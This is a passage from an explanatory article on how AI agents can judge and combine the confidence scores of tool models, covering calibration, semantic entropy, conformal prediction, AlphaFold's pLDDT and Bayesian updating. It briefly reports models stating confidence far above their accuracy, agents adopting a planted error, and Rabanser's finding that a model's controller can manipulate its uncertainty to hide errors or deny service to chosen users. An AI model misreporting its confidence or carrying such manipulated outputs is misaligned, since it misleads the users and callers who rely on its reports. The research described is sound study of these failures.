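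Their remedy, temperature scaling, changes only T. A developer picks the T that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels on a set of examples that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the gardener's three probabilities become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does too. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut one network's expected calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013.

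Scaling by one number does little to change which answers get the high scores, however. If a classifier produces the same logits for a clear photograph and a hopelessly unclear one, and gives both 0.91, then scaling that lowers one score to 0.70 will lower the other to 0.70 too. Rabanser (2025) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

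### Scores from a language model

A language model's nearest equivalent to a class probability comes from its tokens. The product of the token probabilities in an answer is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, but it depends heavily on length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and forty give 0.13, though the longer answer may be just as sound. The geometric mean is 0.95 for both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a second problem, which is that token probabilities mix wording with meaning. A model may give one disease a high probability but split it between the names "early blight" and "*Alternaria* infection". Its token probabilities will then be low, even though either name would give the gardener the same diagnosis.

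A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading off the probability of "true".

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested confidence signals on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first had models choose among labelled options and recorded the probability of the chosen label. In most model families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) had pushed nearly all the probability onto one option, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, the probabilities stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but not in gpt-oss and Magistral.

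P(True) has the same problem, in that many models give nearly every answer a score close to 1. Temperature scaling doesn't help because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

Many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities, so the calling model often can't get them. It can always ask the tool model to state its confidence as a number, but this also worked badly in Müller and colleagues' tests. The instruction-tuned models mostly repeated a few high values that were unrelated to whether their answers were right.

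The best commercial models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place on a particular day. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 because it reported either about 25% or more than 80% confidence for most answers and was often wrong when its confidence was high. Its score is partly due to poor accuracy, but a model whose confidence reflected that accuracy could have matched the guessing score.

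A sub-agent that is well calibrated on short questions may not be on a long job. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or higher, averaging 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the same confidence range, averaging 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. With the full folder, which included irrelevant documents, it averaged 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy, but that gap is within the sampling error for 81 answers. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than these figures show.

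The largest gap between stated and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling and gave a probability for each. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7% over the 87 valid problems, but it solved nine of them (10.3%). It would have had a better Brier score if it had reported 50% every time.

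Yet the order of the model's estimates was informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The model made its estimates before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer. The selection also widened the gap between its estimates and its success rate, because keeping only problems it rated at 50% or more favored those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

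A stated confidence of 90% from a current model is some evidence that the answer is more likely to be right than one given at 60%. The calling model can treat the 90% as a probability only if it has a record of how often the tool model was right at that score on similar work.

### Asking the same question again

Instead of asking a language model how sure it is, a caller can put the question to it several times, with random sampling switched on, and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this agreement by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count. A second model sorts the replies into clusters, placing two replies together if each implies the other. If P(C_k) is the share of probability in cluster k, then

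H = −Σ_k P(C_k) ln P(C_k).

Suppose seven of ten replies about the leaf mean early blight, two mean septoria leaf spot and one means magnesium deficiency. Counting replies gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H = 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Counting needs only the text of the replies, while the original version weights each reply by its token probabilities, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) explains.

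The share of replies in a cluster can also serve directly as a confidence score, here 0.7 for early blight. Of the four signals for long answers in Müller and colleagues' study, only this one was well calibrated, including on questions that took many steps of reasoning. The replies were easy to cluster because each question had a definite answer. Ten free-form summaries of a novel would be much harder to cluster.

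*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the advantage can be smaller. It compared 16 signals on answers given without written reasoning. Two measures of similarity among samples ranked best overall, followed by the plain probability of the whole answer. For the smallest Qwen3 model on trivia questions, one of the similarity measures had an AUROC of 0.70 and the plain probability had 0.68, and both had a calibration error of about 0.5. The overall ranking comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and a similarity score isn't the same as the share of replies that agree, so these results don't contradict the larger study. They do suggest that ten calls won't always give a much better confidence signal than one.

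Repeating a call also can't expose a mistake that the tool makes every time. A language model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten of ten replies, which gives an entropy of zero. An image classifier with frozen weights returns the same label each time it is given the same photograph, so the caller would have to crop or brighten the photograph to see whether the label changes.

### Calibration belongs to a set of inputs

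A single diagnosis is either right or wrong, so a score of 70% describes all the answers that get that score. Guo and colleagues' definition of calibration takes the probability over the full distribution of inputs and labels. The earlier classifier, which was 95% accurate on mostly sharp photographs, could therefore report 95% confidence for every photograph and be perfectly calibrated on that test set. That figure would still be too low for the sharp photographs and much too high for the blurred ones.

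A change in how common the disease is can make a score inaccurate, even when the photographs look the same as before. Suppose a classifier only labels leaves as blighted or healthy. It flags 90% of blighted leaves (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If half of 1,000 leaves have blight, it flags 450 blighted leaves and 50 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If a tenth of them have blight, it flags 90 blighted leaves and 90 healthy ones, so a positive result is right only 50% of the time, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

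If the caller knows both base rates, it can correct for this. Let p be the score, π the share of positive cases in the data on which p was calibrated, and π′ the share among the new cases. Then the corrected score p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

For the blight classifier, p = 0.9 gives odds of 9. The base-rate odds were 1 and are now 1/9, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1 and p′ = 0.5, which matches the count. With more than two labels, the caller multiplies each label's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

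The caller may not know the new base rate, but it can sometimes work it out from how often the tool says yes. If q is the share of positive results, then

π′ = (q − 0.1) / 0.8

for this classifier, where 0.1 is its false positive rate and 0.8 is its sensitivity minus that rate. In the second group q was 0.18, which gives π′ = 0.1, as it should.

All of this assumes that only the mixture of blighted and healthy leaves has changed, not how either kind looks. If the gardener's scratched lens makes healthy leaves look spotted, specificity might fall to 70%. With a tenth of the leaves blighted, the classifier would then flag 36% of them, and only a quarter of those would have blight. A caller that still assumes 90% specificity would estimate that about a third of the leaves are blighted, and would lower its confidence in a positive result only from 90% to 81%, when the right figure is 25%. The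 method also fails if a new condition appears, such as magnesium deficiency, because the classifier has no label for it and therefore no base rate.

### When the inputs themselves change

No simple formula covers a change in the inputs, so researchers have looked for confidence scores that fall automatically when the input is unfamiliar. The best-known candidate is the *deep ensemble*, in which a developer trains several copies of a network on the same data, each from a different random start, and averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) set the goal of high uncertainty on inputs far from the training data. The copies learn much the same answers for familiar photographs, but they are freer to differ on strange ones, where the training data did less to determine the answer.

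The spread of the copies' scores contains information that the average leaves out. If five copies all give early blight 0.6, each score indicates that the photograph is ambiguous. If three give it 1 and two give it 0, the average is still 0.6, but the copies give confident, conflicting answers, which suggests an unfamiliar input. A caller that receives only the average can't distinguish these cases. All the copies also learned from the same data, so they can share its mistakes. A later section covers how far to trust agreement between more varied models.

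Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles with temperature scaling on photographs degraded in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked on clean or lightly degraded photographs, but its calibration error rose steeply as the damage increased. Under heavy damage, ensembles did best. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, and a single network with twice as many filters gave none of it, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

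Temperature scaling has the same weakness on recent models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images on images with artificial cloud added. At one level of cloud, models trained on satellite data had an average calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. This is to be expected, since the developer chose the temperature using only clean images. Ensembles helped somewhat, but the computation they required grew with the number of copies. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) likewise reports that a temperature chosen on one set of data often fails to carry over to another.

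*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and move towards good calibration or slight overconfidence when the data shifts, whereas older models become badly overconfident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which covers 420 trained models, notes conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. A caller therefore can't assume that a tool is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and lower every score by a fixed amount. It needs checked answers from the tool on inputs like its own. At an accuracy of 80%, a hundred checked answers are enough to estimate the tool's true accuracy to within about 8 percentage points.

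### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated.

In the common version, the developer takes 99 labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on and gives each a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. For 90% coverage, the developer uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. In general, for n examples and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the cutoff is 0.85, the tool returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new photograph. With the gardener's rescaled probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains early blight and septoria leaf spot.

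The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its strangeness score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. In those cases, the set contains the true label.

The argument holds only if the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even for a poor classifier, which produces long lists, and a calling model can treat a long list as a sign of doubt. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower on some of them. And if the true condition isn't among the tool's labels, no list can contain it.

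### How a caller shifts its own inputs

Lin and colleagues point out that standard methods for measuring uncertainty often assume independent inputs from one fixed distribution, which generally doesn't hold for an agent acting over several steps. An agent picks its next question based on the last reply. It also picks which questions to ask at all, and that choice can change a tool's accuracy even if the tool and the world stay the same.

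Suppose a tool model is right on 95% of the questions that are easy for the calling model and 70% of those that are hard for it. If 80% of the questions are easy, the tool's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and its provider may publish that figure. But it makes sense for the calling model to answer the easy questions itself and send only the hard ones, and the tool is right on only 70% of those.

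Conformal sets have the same problem. Sets with 90% coverage overall might contain the correct answer for 94% of easy questions and 74% of hard ones, and this caller would get 74% coverage. Its questions are not exchangeable with the provider's examples, because hard questions tend to have high strangeness scores and land near the end of the order more often than they would by chance.

Many systems make this kind of selection on purpose. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe agents that draft an answer and call a tool only when their own uncertainty is high. They add that most such methods cover whether to call the tool but not how to handle uncertainty in its reply. These methods reduce the number of calls, but they also cause the tool's published accuracy to overstate its accuracy on the remaining calls.

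How much this selection harms calibration depends on what the tool's score already takes into account. If the tool gives hard questions suitably low scores, answers scored at 70% are still right 70% of the time, and the caller just sees more low scores. Calibration breaks when the caller selects on something that affects the tool's accuracy but not its score. There may also be little selection in the first place. No language model can work out a protein's structure without a tool, so it sends easy and hard proteins to the structure predictor alike.

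If a calling model rewords its question four times and keeps the reply with the highest confidence, that confidence will also tend to be too high. ChatGPT's overestimates ended up on its list of promising conjectures in much the same way.

The calling model also changes the form of what it sends. It may crop the gardener's photograph or tidy up a rambling question. Ou and colleagues count prompt wording as a separate source of uncertainty, because a paraphrase alone can change a language model's answer. Calibration that a provider measured on questions written by people may therefore not hold for questions written by another model.

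Finally, the provider may replace the tool model while keeping its name and interface the same. Any temperature, cutoff or track record then comes from the old model. Newer models aren't always better calibrated. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation of models. A provider could also distort the scores deliberately. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny service to chosen users, while keeping its accuracy high.

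For honest tools, calibrating on the caller's own requests is a fairly simple fix for much of this. A developer can log the questions the calling model sends, have a random sample of the answers checked, and fit the temperature or the conformal cutoff to that sample, which already reflects how the caller selects and rewords questions. The fit lasts until the calling model, the tool or the users change, so someone has to keep checking answers.

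### AlphaFold's score for each residue

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gives each residue (a unit in the protein chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. This score is a prediction of the residue's lDDT, which measures how well the predicted structure matches an experimental one. lDDT is the share of distances between the residue and its neighbours that match those in the experimental structure, averaged over four tolerances from 0.5 to 4 ångströms. Part of the network learned to predict lDDT by training on proteins whose structures were known.

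A pLDDT of 80 is an estimate of how closely the predicted local structure will match the real one, not an 80% chance of being right, so a calling model that uses it as a probability will get meaningless results. The usual reading is that scores above 90 are very reliable, those from 70 to 90 generally have the backbone right, and those below 50 should not be interpreted as a structure. Low scores also often mark stretches of the protein that have no fixed shape. Because the score varies along the chain, a caller can use it to find the parts that need checking, which it couldn't do with a single score for the whole protein.

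AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, estimates only how accurately each residue is placed relative to its near neighbours. Two compact parts of a protein can therefore each score above 90 even when their predicted position relative to each other is unreliable. To judge how the parts fit together, a caller needs the predicted aligned error, a separate output that estimates how far one residue may be out of place when another is lined up correctly.

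Experimental structures also depend on conditions that AlphaFold 2 doesn't take as input, such as a bound drug molecule. Crystallographers have found confident predictions that differ from their measurements in fine detail and in how whole parts are oriented. Some stretches of a protein take a fixed shape only when they bind a partner, and AlphaFold can predict that bound shape with high confidence when the caller wants to know about the protein alone.

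Agents that design or alter proteins should be especially careful not to take a high pLDDT as evidence that a mutation is harmless. Changing a single residue can ruin a protein's stability while barely changing the predicted structure or its score, because pLDDT was never fitted to predict the effects of mutations.

A caller can read a confidence score backwards. AlphaFold's files store pLDDT in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor. A high B-factor means a less certain position, the opposite of a high pLDDT, so a calling model that reads the column as B-factors will put the most trust in the least certain parts of the prediction.

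## How should the caller combine the tool's answer with what it already believes?

A calling model with a realistic estimate of how often a tool is right must still decide what to do when the tool's answer differs from its own. Probability theory lets it use both by treating the tool's answer as evidence to combine with what it already believes. If it always chose the tool's answer or always chose its own, it would ignore the information in the other.

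### Updating on a tool's answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Before the call, the calling model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. The tool returns B. Write r for this reply. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | r) = P(A) × P(r | A) / P(r),

and the same holds for B. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(r) and leaves

P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(r | A) / P(r | B)].

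When the tool returns B, the caller's new odds of A over B are its old odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often the tool returns B when A is right, divided by how often it returns B when B is right.

If the tool is right 90% of the time on such questions, whichever answer is correct, the ratio is 0.1/0.9. The odds on A fall from 70/30, or 2.33, to 0.26, a probability of about 21%, so the caller should switch to B. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.4/0.6. The odds then fall to 1.56, which leaves A at about 61%, so the caller should keep A. The two answers are equally likely if the tool is right 70% of the time, the same as the caller's initial confidence in A. If the 90% tool had returned A instead, the caller's confidence in A should have risen to 95%.

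This calculation assumes that the caller and the tool make errors independently. Given the right answer, whatever led the caller to favour A must not affect the tool's chance of a mistake. The assumption fails if, for example, a blurred photograph causes errors in both.

The caller's own confidence must also be calibrated. Suppose the caller is choosing between A and B and states 95% confidence in A, but is right only 70% of the time when it states 95%. If a tool that is right 90% of the time returns B, Bayes' rule leaves A at 68% when the caller starts from 95%. Starting from 70% gives the correct figure, 21%. An overconfident caller can therefore apply the rule correctly and still reject most of a good tool's corrections.

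When there are more than two possible answers, the caller needs to know which mistakes the tool makes as well as how accurate it is, because the likelihood ratio depends on both. Suppose there are four answers, the caller assigns 70% probability to A and 10% to each of the others, and a tool that is right 60% of the time returns B. If the tool's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, it returns B in 13% of the cases where A is right, and the probability of A falls to 52%. If it instead returns B in 30% of the cases where A is right, the probability of A is 71%, almost unchanged. A table showing how often the tool confuses each pair of answers is therefore more useful to the caller than a single accuracy figure.

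The caller may also favour an answer that the tool cannot return. Suppose it has noticed yellowing between the veins of the gardener's tomato leaf, and gives magnesium deficiency 60%, early blight 30% and septoria leaf spot 10%. The classifier returns early blight, as it does for 90% of leaves with early blight, 5% of those with septoria and, say, half of those with magnesium deficiency. Multiplying each belief by the matching figure gives 0.27 for early blight, 0.005 for septoria and 0.30 for magnesium deficiency. After normalising, magnesium deficiency falls only to 52%, whereas a caller that adopted the classifier's probabilities would put it at zero. The classifier's test set contained no leaves with magnesium deficiency, so the caller has to guess the figure of one half or collect such leaves to estimate it.

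Some tools return a calibrated probability with each answer, which is better than an average accuracy because it applies to the case at hand. The caller can use it by applying the base-rate correction from the blight example, with its own belief as the new base rate. For instance, if B was the correct answer in 90% of the calibration cases, a score of 0.9 for B shouldn't change the caller's belief.

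### Learning a tool's reliability from outcomes

The best source for a figure like 90% is a record of checked answers, and the usual way to turn such a record into a probability is the Beta distribution. Let θ be the tool's unknown success rate on one kind of question. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b gives each value of θ a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

If the tool is right with probability θ, the probability of a record with s right answers and f wrong ones is θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Combining this with a Beta prior for θ with parameters a and b gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + f, so the caller only needs to keep two running counts. The probability that the next answer is right is the mean of this new distribution, (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

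Setting a = b = 1 treats every success rate as equally likely at first. After 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the mean is 19/22, or 86%, and the caller in the two-answer example should put A at 27% instead of 21%. After 180 right and 20 wrong, the mean is 90%, and its standard deviation has fallen from 7 percentage points to 2. The spread does not affect the update on a single reply, but when it is wide, a few more checked answers could change the estimate a lot.

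One pair of counts for all questions hides the differences between them, such as the classifier's 98% on sharp photographs and 68% on blurred ones. Separate counts for each kind of question show these differences, but each count grows more slowly. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, in which each tool's chance of success depends on features of the task, such as its subject or difficulty. The caller only learns about the tools it calls, so a good tool that fails its first two tasks might never be called again. One remedy the paper suggests is Thompson sampling, in which the software draws a random success rate from each tool's distribution and calls the tool with the highest draw. A tool with a short record has a wide distribution, so it is still called occasionally.

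The record is only as reliable as the checks behind it. A failed unit test is solid evidence that code is wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues also mention whether the user accepted the answer, which is weaker evidence. The gardener with the wrong fungicide will probably accept the diagnosis, so the caller will record the classifier's wrong answer as correct.

Old outcomes can also mislead, because the provider may replace the model or users may start sending different photographs. A simple remedy is to multiply both counts by a number λ slightly below 1 before adding each new outcome. With λ = 0.98, their total levels off at about 50, so the estimate depends mostly on the last hundred or so answers. Suppose a tool has been right 90% of the time over 500 answers, and its provider then replaces the model with one that is right 60% of the time. After another 100 answers, the undiscounted estimate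 is still about 85%, while the discounted one is about 64%. If the tool then contradicts the caller's 70% belief in A, that belief should fall to 61%. The caller would lower it to 29% using the undiscounted estimate and to 57% using the discounted one.

Discounting also makes the estimate less precise when the tool never changes. The discounted estimate keeps fluctuating by about 3 percentage points, while the full record of 500 answers would give the success rate to within about 1.3 points. The right λ therefore depends on how often the tool and its inputs change, which the caller seldom knows.

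### Which part of the system should do the arithmetic?

A language model could in principle do these updates as part of its reasoning, but Papamarkou and colleagues argue against relying on that. They cite tests in which language models' predictions broke rules that Bayesian updating must satisfy, such as giving the same result regardless of the order of the evidence. They also point out that a model's token probabilities describe the next piece of text, not what the agent needs to know, such as whether a program will pass its tests.

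They propose to leave the models as they are and keep the beliefs in the orchestration layer, the software that decides which model or tool to call next. In their main example, this layer tracks the probability that a piece of code will pass its tests. Each message from a code writer, a safety checker or a retrieval agent counts as evidence. Write y for the outcome, z for a message from agent i, and α_i for a weight that reflects how far the system trusts that agent. The update is

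new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × p_i(z | y)^α_i.

With α_i = 1 this is the odds-form update, and a smaller weight weakens the evidence. At α_i = 0.5, the 90% tool's ratio of 1/9 becomes 1/3, and the probability of A falls from 70% to 44% instead of to 21%. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend smaller weights when an agent is noisy or badly calibrated, when its messages repeat evidence the system already has, or when its reliability seems to be drifting.

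The suggested formula for the weights can penalize agents for being called often. An agent's loss on a task is the negative logarithm of the probability that its message implied for the true outcome. The formula adds up these losses over the tasks on which the system called the agent, and gives lower weights to agents with larger totals. A good agent with a hundred calls can therefore end up with a lower weight than a poor one with five. Averaging the losses would avoid this.

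One objection Papamarkou and colleagues discuss is that ordinary prompting may be enough. They concede that there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities hurts prompted agents, and that prompting works well on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. They expect explicit beliefs to matter more as tasks get longer, stakes rise and agents use more tools. The paper reports no experiments to support this prediction and offers its examples as "suggestive starting points". Still, keeping a separate record of beliefs could prevent failures like those of the agents that wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then adopted a planted error.

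Other researchers would rather make the language model itself Bayesian, or train agents by reinforcement learning without any explicit beliefs. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that Bayesian training has not yet produced a breakthrough for large models, and that a system built on a Bayesian model would still have to weigh costs against risks. They accept that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty implicitly, but think explicit probabilities are better when a system has to decide whether more information is worth getting, or whether to decline or call in a person.

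The hardest objection concerns p_i(z | y), the probability of a particular message given the outcome. A small table of counts is enough for a leaf classifier with three labels, but nobody can write this probability down for a sub-agent that returns a page of prose. The paper proposes training a separate model on past messages paired with their outcomes, recalibrating it as new outcomes come in, and reducing α_i when it seems unreliable. That should work for code, where tests supply outcomes frequently. It will work less well for a sub-agent's summary of a novel, because few people check such summaries and false sentences can read just like true ones.

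Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest looking only one call ahead, because working out the exact value of every possible next call would take too much computation. They would keep the agents' written explanations next to the probabilities, since a few numbers could hide the reasons for a decision.

### Measuring the uncertainty of the combined answer

Another approach leaves the caller's answer unchanged and estimates the uncertainty of the whole system, including both the caller and the tool. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) use entropy to measure uncertainty in the request to the tool, the tool's output and the final answer. They assume that once the user's question and the tool's output are fixed, the wording of the request has no further effect on the final answer.

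The total entropy of a, z and y is the same whichever order one adds it up in. In the order in which things happen, it is

H(a, z, y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x).

Starting from the final answer and working back, it is

H(a, z, y | x) = H(y | x) + H(a | x, y) + H(z | a, x, y).

Setting the two equal gives the entropy of the final answer:

H(y | x) = H(y | z, x) + H(z | a) + H(a | x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | a, x, y).

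The positive terms are the calling model's uncertainty after seeing the tool's output, the tool's uncertainty, and the uncertainty about what the calling model will ask. The negative terms remove uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer, and they are very hard to compute because they involve sums over every text the model might have written.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore look at a case in which these terms nearly disappear. If the final answer follows closely from the tool's output, then anyone who sees the answer can tell what the tool returned, and H(z | a, x, y) is close to zero. If the question already contains everything that goes into the request, then learning the answer reveals nothing more about the request, and H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) cancel. What remains is a simple sum,

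H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a),

the answer entropy plus the tool entropy.

The approximation works when the caller relies on the tool, but not when it overrules the tool. For example, a classifier that gives one label 90% and the other 10% has an entropy of 0.33. If the calling model always repeats the label, its answer has zero entropy given that label, so the two entropies sum to 0.33, which is exactly right. If the calling model ignores the tool and always gives the same answer, the sum is still 0.33, but the true entropy of the answer is zero.

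To test the measure, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy built questions from two well-known data sets, one on iris flowers and one on diabetes. GPT-4o turned rows of measurements into short stories. In one, two friends each want a different kind of iris and find a flower with given petal sizes. The calling model had to extract the measurements, send them to a classifier and say which friend would want the flower. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, with semantic entropy listed as answer entropy.

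| Questions | Calling model | Answer entropy alone | Tool entropy alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Llama 3 8B | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Iris | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| Iris | Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes | Mistral 7B | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

The sum did best in every row, but in most rows tool entropy alone came close. Each row rests on 120 questions, so gaps of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the calling model's uncertainty after the call is a poor guide by itself, and in two of the diabetes rows it was barely better than a coin toss.

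The classifier in these tests was an artificial lookup table that picked a label at random for half the questions and gave the correct label a high probability for the other half. Its entropy was high when it picked at random and low when it was probably right. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy state that their method assumes known tool uncertainty, and the lookup table satisfied that assumption by design. When they replaced the table with a document search, the gains were smaller, and for Mistral 7B the sum did no better than the tool entropy alone.

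A real tool can be confidently wrong, and then the measure fails. Suppose the classifier assigns 99% to early blight for a leaf that has magnesium deficiency, and 0.5% to each of its other two labels. The tool entropy is 0.06. The calling model repeats the label every time, so the answer entropy is zero. Their sum, 0.06, is among the lowest the system can produce, and a correct 99% diagnosis would get the same sum. Entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread, not on whether they match the facts. Recalibrating the classifier would not separate the two diagnoses, because it would raise the sum for both.

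The odds-form update at least includes the caller's own view. A caller that had noticed the yellowing between the veins would disagree with the classifier and be less confident in the final answer. Such a disagreement affects the entropy sum only if it makes the caller's answers vary.

### When a result arrives without its uncertainty

All these methods need some measure of the tool's uncertainty, but many tools return only an answer. Suppose a classifier gives early blight 70%, septoria leaf spot 20% and late blight 10%, but returns only "early blight". If a laboratory test later rules out early blight, the caller can't tell from the tool's answer which of the other two is more likely. With the probabilities, it could have rescaled them to 67% for septoria and 33% for late blight.

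*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a near-tie and a confident decision look identical once an agent has turned them into a tool call, a search query or a filled-in form. The tidy format can even make a doubtful result look checked. Passing an uncertainty signal along with the result reduced the receiving model's overconfidence for every model tested.

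A calling model can also receive a number intact but misinterpret it, for example by reading AlphaFold's pLDDT as a probability. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording what each signal is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and what decision it is meant to serve, because any of these can change between the tool and the caller.

A long chain of steps can lose uncertainty along the way, so that each step looks safe when the whole is not. For example, an agent might pick a diagnosis and then a treatment. It would diagnose early blight in 60% of runs and septoria in 40%, and it is always certain of the treatment once it has a diagnosis. The second step of any single run therefore shows no uncertainty. But if the two diseases need different treatments, the treatment varies across runs as much as the diagnosis does.

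Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. For the decision y_t at step t,

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | earlier decisions, x) + I(y_t ; earlier decisions | x).

The conditional entropy is the step's intrinsic uncertainty, which is zero for the treatment. The mutual information I is the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, which here is all of the treatment's uncertainty. Computing I exactly would require exploring every path the agent might take. UProp instead samples ten runs and draws ten alternative decisions at each step. Its estimate of inherited uncertainty is higher when the alternatives at the preceding step differ more.

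On tasks in a Linux system, UProp's uncertainty predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models. The best standard method, which averages the entropy of the individual steps, reached 0.748. On questions that need several Wikipedia searches, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. When Duan and colleagues removed the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 4 to 7 points. That drop overstates the value of including inherited uncertainty, because UProp without it did worse than the standard method, and the full version beats the standard method by about 2 points. They also found that inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the formula adds a term for every earlier step.

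A receiving model can also correct a mistake instead of inheriting it. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for both by working in log-odds. Let b be the log-odds that the receiver is wrong, judged from its own output, and let r be the estimated probability that the sender was wrong. Their estimate of the log-odds of an error is

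b + (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁,

where δ₀ is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right and δ₁ its effect if the sender was wrong. A small network, trained on past exchanges, estimates both from the text. Suppose the receiver has rejected the sender's answer, with δ₀ = 1, δ₁ = −1 and b = 0. If the sender had a 20% chance of being wrong, the receiver's risk of error rises from 50% to 65%. If the sender had an 80% chance of being wrong, the risk falls to 35%. In tests with small Qwen3 models, the method improved AUROC by about 0.05 on average over an established baseline. It can only judge an exchange after the receiver has answered.

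*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information a tool should hand over, using a sender that saw part of the evidence and a receiver that saw the rest later. The full version of the method passes on every candidate answer with its probability and a compressed copy of the sender's internal activations for that candidate. Small trained networks then revise the probabilities as new evidence arrives. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in the end with different handoffs.

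| Questions | Before the new evidence | Probabilities only | Short text summary | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 65.2 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HotpotQA (open answers) | 47.9 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

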